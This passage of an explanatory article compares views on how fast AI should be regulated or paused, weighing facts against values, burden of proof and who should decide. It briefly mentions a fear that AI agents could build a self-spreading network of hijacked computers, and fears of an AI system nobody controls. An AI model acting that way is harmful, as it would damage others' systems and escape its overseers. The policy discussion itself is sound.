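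| Allow by default | Nearly always | Slowly enough for companies and courts to respond | Little, because people learn mainly from use | A great deal, in lost benefits and lost ground to China |

The answers can differ from one risk to another. The assumptions behind gradual regulation fit bad medical advice from a chatbot fairly well, because a company can measure the problem and change the model. They are a poor fit for a self-spreading network of hijacked computers, which Amodei fears AI agents could build within 6 to 12 months. It makes little sense to choose one of the four policies for everything AI does, although people often argue publicly as if one policy had to cover it all.

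### Facts and values

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can investigate. They can measure how far Chinese models are behind American ones and how quickly hospitals and power companies adopt AI. They can also check whether drugs are waiting for trials and whether months of extra alignment work make a model behave better in real use. But some answers will arrive too late, because the most direct proof that a catastrophe was possible would be that it had happened.

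Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, so more test data can't settle them. Suppose a year's delay would certainly cause 100,000 deaths because cures would arrive later, and would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in 10,000. The expected number of deaths is then the same with or without the delay. Some people would accept the delay because a disaster on that scale could destroy whole societies. Others would reject it because they don't think governments should let patients die to prevent something that will probably never happen.

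People also differ over which disaster they most want to avoid. Some most fear an AI system that nobody controls, and others most fear an authoritarian government that controls a very powerful one. Two people could agree that a pause would make the first less likely and the second more likely, and still disagree about whether to pause.

Where to place the burden of proof depends on both facts and values. Researchers can estimate how often a test would wrongly pass a dangerous system or fail a safe one, but someone has to decide which mistake is worse. People also disagree about who should decide. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wants democratic processes to determine the pace of AI progress. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer for the subscribers who sued over the slowdown, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.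 Wolfe and Rowley disagree about the slowdown, but neither wants to leave the decision to the companies.
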